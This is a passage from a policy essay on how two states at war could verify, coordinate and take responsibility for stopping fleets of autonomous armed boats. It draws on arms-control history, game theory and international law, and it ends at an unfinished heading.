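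The second figure follows from the first if the backup fails at most 1 per cent of the time and independently of the main device, since 1 per cent of 10 per cent is 0.1 per cent. Of 1,000 scattered mines, up to 100 could still be dangerous after a month, but at most one after four months. These are design requirements, so they don't guarantee the same results in mud or extreme heat.

Similar limits might have helped in Hormuz. Suppose Iran had 80 working mines in the water by 23 April, all built to this standard. By 23 May, no more than about 8 would still have been active, and the risk per trip in the rough calculation above would have fallen from about 46 per cent to 6 per cent. By 21 August, six days before Cooper announced that his forces had cleared the main routes, the chance that even one mine still worked would have been about 8 per cent. Waiting for the backups would therefore have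 taken almost as long as clearing the mines. Most of the benefit would have come in the first month, and only if shipowners had believed what Iran told them about the timers.

The protocol allows a state to use anti-personnel mines without these devices, as long as it lays them by hand or vehicle and keeps them in a marked, fenced and guarded area. The same principle could apply to autonomous weapons. A timer matters far more on a boat that A sends across the strait and may lose contact with than on one that A keeps inside a patrolled area and in constant contact.

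The numbers are too loose for A's fleet. Under the 30-day standard, 10 of its 100 boats could still be attacking a month after launch, and each could sink several ships. If a truce begins at noon, the boats must stop within hours, and they probably need a backup that fails much less often than once in 100.

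## How could each side check that the other has switched off?

Suppose governments A and B both order their boats to stop at noon, and all of B's boats that A's satellites can see appear idle. A still needs to know whether those boats are inactive, how quickly B could restart them, and whether B has others that A has never seen. Verification means checking this through observation, inspection or data instead of taking B's word for it.

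Rivals have managed to check on each other's larger weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the naval powers limited their biggest warships in the 1920s without inspections, because spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice a ship that took years to build. Later, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union watch each other's fixed missile silos.

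Counting B's boats would show much less, because autonomy lies largely in software. B could change a setting back within minutes of an inspection, as Altmann and Sauer warned. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, while a nuclear weapons programme needs special materials and large machines. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves.

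In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of agreement on AI, deliberately assuming difficult conditions. They thought a few years of serious work could make rules on data centres verifiable, but they rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort.

A truce requires less verification than most rules on autonomous weapons. Under a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely piloted ones, someone would have to establish whether a person had chosen each target. Under a truce, any attack by B's boats is a violation, regardless of who or what chose the target. And a boat without missiles can do little except ram, whatever its software. A may therefore learn more by checking what B's boats can physically do than by checking how they make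 decisions.

### Watching the boats

Kallenborn suggests looking for signs of autonomy in how weapons behave, such as reacting faster than a person could, operating in numbers too large for any group of people to control, or adapting together to unexpected events. If one of B's boats returns fire within a second, software almost certainly made the decision. But a slow reaction doesn't show that a person decided, since B could program its boats to wait.

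Idle boats offer even less to observe. Suppose B's fleet would attack something on 30 per cent of days if it were still active. If A starts 50 per cent sure that B has stopped, three quiet days should raise its confidence to about 74 per cent. But if B may have told its boats to hold their fire until A relaxes, those three days are much weaker evidence.

Captured weapons can reveal more. Kallenborn notes that a drone with no means of receiving remote commands very probably operated autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have. Investigators drew the first conclusion from the missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia. But a military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and a wreck shows only how one weapon worked on one day. A could use a wreck to check B's claims about its boats, but not to find out what the rest of the fleet was doing.

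### Moving the boats and removing their missiles

B could bring its boats into a harbour that A can watch. If the harbour were 150 kilometres from A's fleet, boats travelling at 40 knots would reach the fleet in about two hours. A satellite that passed every three hours would not give enough warning, because the boats could leave just after one pass and arrive before the next. A would need a camera at the harbour mouth or inspectors on the quay.

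B could also take the missiles off and store them elsewhere under seal. Suppose refitting them takes 48 hours and the journey takes two, so B needs 50 hours to attack. If A has removed its own missiles and also needs 48 hours to refit them, it has only two hours to notice B's preparations and start refitting. When both sides need the same time to rearm, A's margin is the travel time. Removing the missiles still helps, because two days of work with cranes and lorries is much easier to spot than a change of software. A's coastal missiles could also be ready long before B's boats.

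Inspectors could check a random sample of boats instead of opening every one. If B had secretly left missiles on 10 of its 100 boats, checking 20 at random would find at least one of the 10 about 90 per cent of the time. If A was 60 per cent sure beforehand that B had complied, and expected any cheating to be on that scale, a clean result should raise its confidence to about 94 per cent, above even the harsher threshold of 86 per cent. If only two boats were armed, the same check would find at least one of them just 36 per cent of the time, though two boats would also do less harm.

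Removing a small part, such as a circuit board from each launcher, would be quicker. It would also be much easier to undo, because B could hide spare boards more easily than spare missiles.

On-site inspections have helped verify disarmament before. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could lose track of these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers, so the two governments agreed to inspect each other's sites.

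### Sealed logs of human decisions

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed checking compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons by verifying, after a particular attack, that a person had ordered it. Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option. Both were members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots.

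Suppose an operator at a console orders a remotely controlled boat to fire. The console saves a record of the video the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record secret. A computer calculates a hash of the record, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone later changed a single bit of it. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time.

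A second glass box on the boat records when the weapon fires, and the console sends it the hash. The time recorded by the console's box must be earlier than the time of firing. Inspectors from an international body visit regularly to collect the hashes, which look like gibberish, so the inspectors learn nothing from them. If another state claims that the boat acted alone, the owner hands over the record of that one attack. The inspectors then recalculate the hash from the record and check that it matches the one they hold.

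A match proves only that nobody has altered the record since the attack, so a record that was false from the start could also match. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is hard to show that a particular person gave a command. A state might film an officer pressing a button while software chose the target. Or the officer might really give the command but approve whatever the computer suggests, as the Patriot crews tended to.

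The scheme would need changes to work in the strait, because the boats there choose their own targets and so there is no operator's decision to record. The glass boxes on A's boats could instead record when each boat received the stop order and how many missiles it fired afterwards. Inspectors could then confirm that 90 boats had received the order at noon and had not fired since. They could not check the ten strays until somebody recovered them, and the records would not show what the 90 would do after the inspectors left.

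Gubrud and Altmann later argued, in a summary called *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that the logs, routine inspections and national intelligence should together be enough to deter cheating. Part of their case in 2013 was that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale tests, which a state would struggle to hide. That may still be true of a new swarm, but it doesn't help A check B's boats, which have already been fighting for weeks.

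### Markings and built-in limits

Ships already use lights to tell other crews about their condition. For example, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly shows two red lights, one above the other. A and B could agree on similar signals for boats that are under human control, operating autonomously or switched off. This would help two honest navies avoid accidents, because a patrol captain would know which boats to keep away from. But the signal would be only the owner's claim, and B could change a light as easily as a setting. An accurate signal would also show an attacker which boats were defenceless.

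A built-in limit restricts what the weapon can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about the larger problem of how the United States might assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its more speculative ideas include "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, and geofencing, which limits where a weapon can operate.

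Patell and Guest write that an active shield would need rivals to be confident that the limit was real, that the owner could not remove it, and that the owner was not building replacements without it. Weapons with the limit would also have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal, and they would have to be hard to deceive. An owner might feed a weapon false evidence of an attack to unlock it, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each side would therefore have a reason to negotiate for a rule that it secretly knew how to exploit.

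Geofencing is simpler because the weapon has to determine only its location, not who started the fighting. But if A's boats could fire only on A's side of the strait, B would worry that A could send them a new boundary by radio. A would worry that B might broadcast false satellite signals during an attack, so that the boats calculated that they were over the line and stopped working.

The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, which Patell and Guest also discuss, suggest that locking a weapon is feasible. These locks stop an individual from using a weapon without authority, but they don't stop the military as a whole from using it. If A's headquarters held the code that unlocked its boats, the lock would reassure A's president more than it would reassure B.

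None of these methods answers all of A's questions about B's boats.

| Method | Are the boats inactive now? | Could B restart them quickly? | Has B hidden others? | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching behaviour | Weak evidence, since they may be waiting | No evidence | Only if one appears or attacks | Routine intelligence work |
| Examining captured boats | No, only how those boats worked | Sometimes, if B has not encrypted the software | No | Investigators already examine drones |
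| Monitored harbour | Yes, if the watch is continuous | No, but A gets a warning when they leave | No | Used for missile sites, not for autonomous boats |
| Removing missiles | They cannot fire | Only after a refit | No, and B may have spare missiles | Similar to past missile inspections |
| Sealed logs | Only up to the last reading | No evidence | No | A conceptual sketch |
| Markings | Only if B is honest | No evidence | No | Ships' lights, but no agreed signal for autonomy |
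| Built-in limits | Yes, if the limit forbids attack and is genuine | Only if B cannot remove the limit | No | Some weapons have area limits, but rivals do not check them |

### Boats that B has not declared

All the methods in the table work better on boats that A knows about. To find hidden ones, A would have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and visits to shipyards.

Some proposals for controlling military AI would instead monitor the computers that train it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for several countries to check each other and for a shared system to track the computing power used for military AI. Such a system could reveal a very large project, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. For example, B could train software to recognise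 a warship by its outline without a large data centre.

Checking is harder when the truce allows fewer boats. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden warheads matter more when the other side has none. If A and B each keep 40 boats active in their own waters, five hidden boats add an eighth to B's strength. If both switch off everything, B could use the same five boats to sink A's fleet, which could not shoot back.

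### How inspections can help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring reveals more than whether a side is cheating. An agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter the inspected side from cheating, but not so much useful information that the inspecting side would rather attack. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

In the strait, suppose B secretly values being the only side switched on at 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Keeping the truce is worth 4 to B. If B cheats and A notices in time to restart its boats, both are fighting again and B gets 2. Let d be the chance that A notices in time. Cheating is worth 5 − 3d to B on average, so B does better by complying if d is more than one third.

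The inspections that raise d, A's chance of catching B, also show A's officers where B's boats are and how B protects them. Suppose an attack on B's idle fleet would be worth 3 to A without this knowledge and 3 + 2d with it. Peace is worth 4, so A prefers it as long as d is below 50 per cent. Any level of inspection that puts d between 33 and 50 per cent will then work. But if the inspectors learn twice as much about B's weaknesses, an attack is worth 3 + 4d, and A would rather attack once d passes 25 per cent. No level of inspection can then satisfy both sides, because d still has to be at least 33 per cent.

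In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a side was cheating. This would hold however great the temptation to cheat, and even if the monitoring were imperfect. The result does not fully apply to the boats. In the main version of the model, the inspecting side gives up no weapons, so an agreement with perfect monitoring leaves it no weaker than before. But A has to switch off its fleet, and learning at once that B has restarted is little use to A if B's boats arrive before A's are ready.

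Coe and Vaynman's history includes the disastrous case of Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Other scholars have suggested that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite later research that found no evidence for this.

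Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for a different reason. Its stocks of war material had run very low, and it did not want France, which was relying on British help against Germany, to find out. Innocent governments can have strong reasons to keep inspectors away, so if B refuses to let A's engineers aboard its boats, A should not be too quick to conclude that B is cheating.

### Reading the kill-switch code

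Kill-switch code is particularly awkward to inspect because it can reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit. To confirm that A's boats will obey a stop order, B's engineers would want to see how a boat recognises a genuine order, what it does when it loses contact, and how long its permission to attack lasts. A could show the software that recognises an order while withholding the secret codes that authenticate it. But A would have to reveal how long the permission lasts for B's engineers to confirm it, and B would then know how long to jam the boats if the war resumed. Other parts of the code might show how close a ship can come before a boat opens fire.

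The inspection might also be inconclusive, because A could show B's engineers one version of the software and run another on the boats. Inspectors could compare a hash of each boat's software with a hash of the approved version, but they would have to trust the boat's computer to report its hash correctly. Harack and colleagues warn that reliable checks on digital systems usually have to cover the whole "stack", meaning the hardware and the layers of software that run on it.

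### Checking without seeing the secrets

Kallenborn proposes examining how weapons behave in combat and punishing violations afterwards, which requires no access to a rival's code. This suits a long truce in which a violation means the loss of one patrol vessel, since A can respond and the truce may survive. It offers little protection against a surprise attack on A's whole fleet, because A would discover the violation only when B's boats arrived.

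Each side can also design its checks to reveal as little as possible beyond whether the other has complied. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, American negotiators proposed inspections at any place and any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round, they proposed a sensor at one missile factory. It could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. Both governments accepted the risk that some violations would go unnoticed.

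A similar device at B's harbour mouth could count the boats going out and send A only the number. Daley (2026) calls this property "filterability" in *Proving the Negative*, an article about limits on training advanced AI. He adds that the inspected side should be able to check what the device collected, but he is cautious about how well it would work against a determined state. Even simple records can reveal more than their owner intended, especially as the software for analysing them improves. Years of harbour counts, for instance, might show A how often B's boats break down.

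A neutral third party could inspect both fleets and tell each government only whether the other was complying. In principle, this would remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy. But B might doubt that the inspectors would report A's violations, or fear that A had spies among them. The second fear is hard to dismiss because US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy in the 1990s.

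The third party could also hold assets in escrow. Patell and Guest discuss this arrangement, in which a state forfeits the assets if it breaks its promise. A and B might each leave their missiles in a neutral port. Restarting the war would then take longer, and the state that did so would lose its missiles. The two governments would have to agree on when to return the missiles, and a state ready to restart the war might also be ready to take them back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the custodian could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, so an aggressor would have to strike its enemy and the port at the same time.

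Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements rather than results of seismology. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

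Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat each remaining way to cheat as proof that the agreement cannot work, and then to demand more access, which makes the other side more afraid of spies. He recommends that rivals test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, and its methods later became part of a comprehensive test ban treaty, but the work took two decades. A and B could test a harbour sensor much faster, though probably not in the few days they might have for arranging a ceasefire.

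## How could two rivals switch off together?

If A and B idle their fleets at the same moment, neither has to stop first. But one government has to propose a time and the other has to accept it, and their messages may have to travel over links that the two navies have spent weeks trying to jam.

### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two generals camped on separate hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured.

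General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack until B confirms. B confirms, but he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So B waits for A to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. If some exchange of messages could make both generals attack, there would be a shortest one. Whoever sends the last message in it attacks without knowing whether that message arrived. Since neither general may ever attack alone, the other must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The exchange would therefore have worked without its last message, so it can't have been the shortest.

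The generals have common knowledge of the attack only if both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level to this chain, so they never reach common knowledge. A joint shutdown has the same structure, with going idle in place of attacking, so A and B will never switch off if they insist on certainty.

A doesn't need certainty, because in the milder case it should switch off once it is more than 67 per cent sure that B will too. But even a long series of confirmations may not make it that sure. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that two players can exchange many confirmations and still behave very differently from players with common knowledge. Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) explains the reasoning with the two generals, and the same reasoning applies to the boats.

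If A's government decides to stop, its computer proposes doing so at noon. B's computer automatically confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost. Suppose A has sent its proposal and heard nothing. Either the proposal got lost, or it arrived and B's reply got lost. There is a 51 per cent chance that the proposal got lost, in which case B doesn't know about the plan and stays on. A therefore sees at most a 49 per cent chance that B will stop, which is below its threshold, so A stays on too.

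B may instead have received the proposal, confirmed it, and then heard nothing. Again, B's own message is slightly more likely to be the one that got lost. In that case A has heard nothing and will stay on, so B should stay on too. The same argument applies after the third message and every later one. Better radios don't help, because even if only one message in 1,000 got lost, A's estimate after a silence would still be just under 50 per cent.

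Officials who had watched 17 confirmations arrive would probably switch off anyway, since few people reason through 17 steps. The argument also fails if being the only side switched off is not very dangerous. If A could restart its boats in time nine times out of ten, its threshold would be about 38 per cent. A would then switch off despite the silence, and B would have no reason to fear that A would leave its boats on.

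A and B could also agree to send fewer messages. Suppose A sends one proposal, B sends one confirmation, and both ignore anything further. B switches off when it receives the proposal, 95 per cent sure that its confirmation will arrive. A switches off only when it receives the confirmation, so it knows that B has the plan. The side that sends the last message bears the remaining risk of being off alone, so it should be the side that this would harm less.

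Morris and Shin distinguish generals who follow an agreed rule from generals who reconsider at each stage what is best for themselves. Those who follow the rule can succeed almost every time with a single reliable message. The boats are like the rule-following generals because their software does what its programmers wrote, but their governments can still reconsider and change the orders at 11:59.

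### Clocks, deadlines and mediators

In Halpern and Moses's analysis, the obstacle is uncertainty about whether and when messages will arrive, rather than slow delivery. If every message were certain to arrive within a minute and both sides shared a clock, A could include the sending time in its proposal. A minute after that time, both would know the plan and know that the other knew it. Nobody can guarantee delivery through jamming, but A and B can agree on the switch-off time before they depend on their radios. If both delegations sit at one table while somebody reads out "noon on Friday", each hears it and sees the other hear it.

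The clocks don't have to agree perfectly. Halpern and Moses show that acting at exactly the same instant requires common knowledge, but that weaker forms of knowledge are enough for acting within a short interval of each other. A 30-second difference between the clocks does little harm when the fleets are 20 kilometres apart, but at 500 metres a boat could reach the other fleet before the slower clock showed noon.

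A standing deadline could remove the need for a last-minute message. *Common knowledge revisited* gives Halpern and Moses's theorem that, where messages may fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any communication. A and B could therefore agree in peacetime that all permissions to attack lapse at noon on the first day of each month unless both governments publicly renew them. If all communication failed, the agreement would require both fleets to stop. But B could secretly renew its own boats' permissions, so the deadline would coordinate the two governments only if both were honest.

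Keeping the agreement simple also helps. Morris and Shin consider people who all want to choose nearly the same action from a continuous range, when the best choice depends on circumstances. Even if the best choice is very close to common knowledge, they may be able to coordinate only on a fixed convention that ignores the circumstances. A truce that always starts at noon should therefore be easier to coordinate than one whose starting time depends on the weather or the state of the radio network.

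A mediator can help by sending the same message to both sides. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), two players informed this way can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. The highest failure rate they can tolerate depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose a neutral state sends "stop at noon" to A and B separately, and each message has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If A receives the message, it can be 95 per cent sure that B has it too, and neither has to wait for a reply. With the boats' payoffs, this would work with a failure rate of up to 33 per cent in the milder case and 14 per cent in the harsher one.

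### Ten boats at a time

Clocks and mediators help if each government wants to stop as long as the other does, but not if either would rather have the only active fleet. In that case, A and B could stop in stages, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one stage.

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach to the Cold War, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for a deal and invites the other to respond. If the other reciprocates, the next step can be riskier. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

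President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban. The announcement may have helped, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and their governments had been negotiating over tests for years. Like the Soviet testing halt of 1985, Kennedy's offer carried little risk if the other side ignored it.

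The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave a more formal reason for small steps in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's last move. Axelrod concluded that rivals will cooperate only if future rounds matter enough that cheating now would leave them worse off. He therefore suggested dividing a disarmament treaty into many stages.

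In the version of the boats example where having the only active fleet is worth 5 points to B, peace is worth 4 and continued fighting 2. If both fleets are supposed to stop in a single step, B can gain 1 point by cheating. If the shutdown instead has ten steps, with both sides withdrawing ten boats to harbour at each, every completed step is worth 0.2 points to each side, because the ten steps together raise the total from 2 to 4. If B keeps its ten boats at sea while A withdraws ten, B gains about a tenth of the full advantage, or 0.1 points. A then stops withdrawing, and B loses the 0.2 points it would have gained from each later step.

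In Lanchester's model of combat, where a fleet's strength is the square of its size, B's position changes as follows if it attacks before A can bring any boats back.

| Step at which B cheats | Active boats, B against A | Boats B loses in sinking A's active fleet | Value of the later steps B gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 against 90 | 56 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 60 against 50 | 27 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 20 against 10 | 3 | 0.2 |
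| 10 | 10 against 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step, B would give up 1.8 points to gain 0.1, and it would lose more than half its fleet in a battle. At the tenth step, B has no later steps to lose and no active boats to fight. The gain is also probably more than 0.1 by then, because ten boats can do far more against an undefended coast than against 90 other boats.

A weak last step can undermine the earlier ones. If A expects B to cheat at step 10, A won't take that step. B then has nothing to lose by cheating at step 9, so A won't take that step either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Real governments may not look that far ahead, but one that expects trouble at the end has reason to hesitate near the middle.

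A and B can make the last step safer by keeping some boats active. Suppose each keeps 40 in its own waters, so the shutdown ends after six steps. If B cheats at the sixth step, it has 50 active boats against A's 40, and it would lose 20 of them sinking A's. A would also have time to call for help or bring boats back during the battle. But 80 armed boats would remain in the strait, and any of them could still attack by mistake.

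Benefits that continue after the last step also give B something to lose. Suppose an open strait brings each side trade worth 0.05 points a month, and A can close it to B's ships. If B cheats for a gain of 0.1 and A closes the strait, B is worse off by the third month. The backward reasoning has no starting point because the trade has no planned last month. But B may care more about an island it could take tomorrow than about next year's trade.

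The order of withdrawal matters too. If A withdraws ten boats at a time and waits for B to match it, A is ten boats behind during each wait. If A starts with five and the two sides then take turns withdrawing ten, neither is more than five boats behind until the final withdrawals.

Accidents are a bigger problem for strict reciprocity. Suppose each boat has a 5 per cent chance of missing its order to withdraw. All ten of A's boats would leave on time in about 60 per cent of steps, and the chance of their doing so ten steps in a row would be less than 1 per cent. If B stopped cooperating whenever a boat was missing, the process would almost certainly stall.

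Axelrod saw that two players using Tit for Tat could fall into a feud that neither could end, and suggested that it might be better to return only nine-tenths of the injury. Similarly, B could tolerate up to two missing boats at each step. A would then have about an 89 per cent chance of staying within the limit at all ten steps. To stop A from using this tolerance to keep 20 boats at sea, the agreement could require A to account for missing boats before the step after next.

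### Firing only when fired upon

A government can also reduce the danger without sending its boats home. Horowitz and Scharre, in a CNAS report, discuss a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous weapon fires only after an enemy has fired on it. One state could adopt the rule alone and announce that its boats will shoot back if attacked. If every state adopted it, no boat would start a fight as long as all the boats followed the rule and correctly recognised an attack.

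This rule is less risky for A than switching off. Suppose B attacks first and sinks 30 of A's 100 boats before the others respond. In Lanchester's model, A's remaining 70 boats would lose but sink 29 of B's, whereas B would lose none by attacking a fleet that was switched off. The rule protects A better if the fleets are far enough apart for A's boats to detect incoming missiles before many of them hit.

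A shoot-second rule might also have stopped the six-second exchange, because A's boat would not have fired at a boat that had only swerved towards it. But B's software had mistaken a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch, so B's boat might have fired at once if it had permission to answer rockets.

The programmers could make the rule stricter by requiring an actual hit, but that would mean losing the first boat. They would also need to decide whether one boat may defend another, because if it may, a single mistaken shot could still draw both fleets into the fight.

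Horowitz and Scharre point out that rules about behaviour are easier to check than limits on software, because A can see whether B's boats fire, cross a line or approach too closely. The best rules would also be self-enforcing, so that breaking them harms whoever does it. For instance, a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots gives the enemy a reason to ignore genuine surrenders.

### Separation zones and hotlines

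Moving the fleets apart makes a shoot-second rule easier to keep. If A and B each agree to stay 10 kilometres from a line down the middle of the strait, any armed boat within that distance of the line is a violation, whatever its software is doing. The distance also gives an officer time to call the other side before deciding how to respond.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest closing some areas to autonomous weapons, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes and waters that two countries claim. They acknowledge that governments may resist where the danger is greatest, because staying out of disputed territory can look like giving up a claim to it. They expect such zones to work best where rivals already agree on which area is in dispute and have ways to keep their forces from clashing.

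China and India's agreements about their disputed Himalayan border provide some evidence of what such rules can do. They did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. But both armies generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths. The soldiers could still fight with stones and clubs. A boat armed only with missiles could not fight without them, so a rule forbidding their use would have a larger effect, provided the software obeyed it.

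Hotlines help governments interpret what has happened. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up. In the strait, A could use a line between the two naval headquarters to warn B about a stray boat, and B could ask about a strange manoeuvre before treating it as an attack. Horowitz and Scharre note that officials may feel less pressure to look tough in private than in public.

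A phone call might prevent a second exchange of fire, though it would come too late to stop a first one that lasts six seconds. If B hears within ten minutes that A has ordered all its boats to hold fire, B can wait to see whether they do. A dishonest government could make the same call to delay B's response, so A would be more convincing if its boats also moved away.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

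Horowitz and Scharre proposed combining several of these measures in an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would write down how their autonomous weapons should behave near other countries' autonomous weapons, especially at sea and in the air. They would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult about incidents, perhaps by hotline. The agreement would need to be clear enough for each side to know what to expect, but it would not have to be legally binding.

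Their main model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding, and the two governments had been negotiating about it since 1967. The agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships. It also established signals for communicating intentions and the presence of submarines, and regular meetings between the two navies.

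The agreement covered actions that a captain could see from another ship, such as a sudden turn or a gun aimed at that ship. It did not limit the number of ships or require inspections. Officers could raise complaints at the meetings. A similar rule for the boats might forbid them to come within 2 kilometres of another navy's vessels or to lock a targeting radar onto those vessels.

Evidence that the 1972 agreement prevented war is limited. The 2021 CNAS report cites the agreement's perceived success. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz wrote more cautiously that it had reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". American–Soviet relations were also improving in 1972, so the agreement's effect is hard to isolate. Deliberate confrontations also continued. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, although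 nobody opened fire.

China and the United States have similar agreements from 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft have continued. There might have been more without the agreements, but the continuing incidents suggest that rules can do little when a government creates incidents on purpose to assert a claim.

Horowitz expects an agreement on autonomous weapons to work best in peacetime, which is a serious limitation for A and B because they are already at war. Telling B where A's boats are may prevent an accident in peacetime, but during a battle it would help B attack them. If the two navies had agreed on signals and set up a hotline before the war, however, they could use them on the first day of a truce without negotiating them first.

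### The submarine rules of the First World War

Older rules of naval war failed when obeying them put a side in danger. Under prize law, which European states had developed over centuries, a warship normally had to stop and search a merchant ship, and make sure its crew and passengers were safe, before sinking it.

A large surface warship could do this without much risk, but a submarine could not. It had to surface to stop a ship, which exposed its thin hull to gunfire and ramming. It also had no room for the people it was supposed to protect. Britain armed many merchant ships and sent out warships disguised as harmless freighters, so a German captain who followed the rules might lose his submarine.

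Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in 1915. It accepted tighter limits in May 1916 after the United States threatened to break off relations. The threat of American intervention restrained Germany for about nine months, much as continuing trade might restrain B after the last step of a shutdown. It stopped working in February 1917, when German leaders dropped the limits because they hoped to defeat Britain before American help could make a difference. The United States entered the war in April.

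Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the incentive to break prize law was too strong and that states failed to adapt it to submarines. The two navies gave up much less under the 1972 agreement, because neither needed to ram the other's ships to defend itself. If the boats had to come within 200 metres of a ship to identify it before firing, the rule would probably fail as prize law did, because the ship could sink the boat first. A rule to stay 10 kilometres from the middle of the strait would be easier to follow, because boats that obeyed it would be further from the enemy's guns.

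## Who answers for a weapon that keeps fighting, and what have states agreed?

Three hours into a truce, one of A's stray boats sinks a B patrol vessel, and 12 sailors die. State A may be responsible to state B under international law, whatever anyone in A intended. A criminal court may convict a person, such as the admiral who sent the boat out, but only if that person committed a crime. The two governments may also practise mutual accountability by explaining incidents to each other and accepting the consequences, with or without a court.

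### What does A owe B?

A state breaks international law when conduct attributable to it violates one of its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this rule in 2001, in articles that courts often follow although they have not been made into a treaty. A's navy is part of the state, so its conduct counts as A's even if an officer exceeded his orders. If A promised that all its boats would stop at noon and one of them sinks a ship at three o'clock, A has broken its promise. B does not have to prove that anyone in A intended the sinking.

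A might plead that the jamming was force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. But a state loses this excuse if it accepted the risk, and A sent out boats that carry on without contact, knowing that B had jammers. A would do better to promise less, for example by agreeing to a truce that gave out-of-contact boats until 6 p.m. to stop. A sinking at 3 p.m. would still be a disaster, but it might not be a breach.

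A state responsible for a violation must end it and repair the harm, for instance with compensation and an apology. B may have trouble collecting, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. B can go back to war much more quickly, because the Hague Regulations of 1907, which govern war on land, let one side denounce an armistice after a serious violation by the other and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. If private individuals break the armistice on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand punishment or compensation.

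A stray boat fits neither rule well, because it belongs to A's navy but attacks against A's wishes. A and B could settle the matter in the truce, for example by agreeing that an attack by a boat A had already reported missing would entitle B to compensation but not to restart the war.

### Could the admiral be guilty of a crime?

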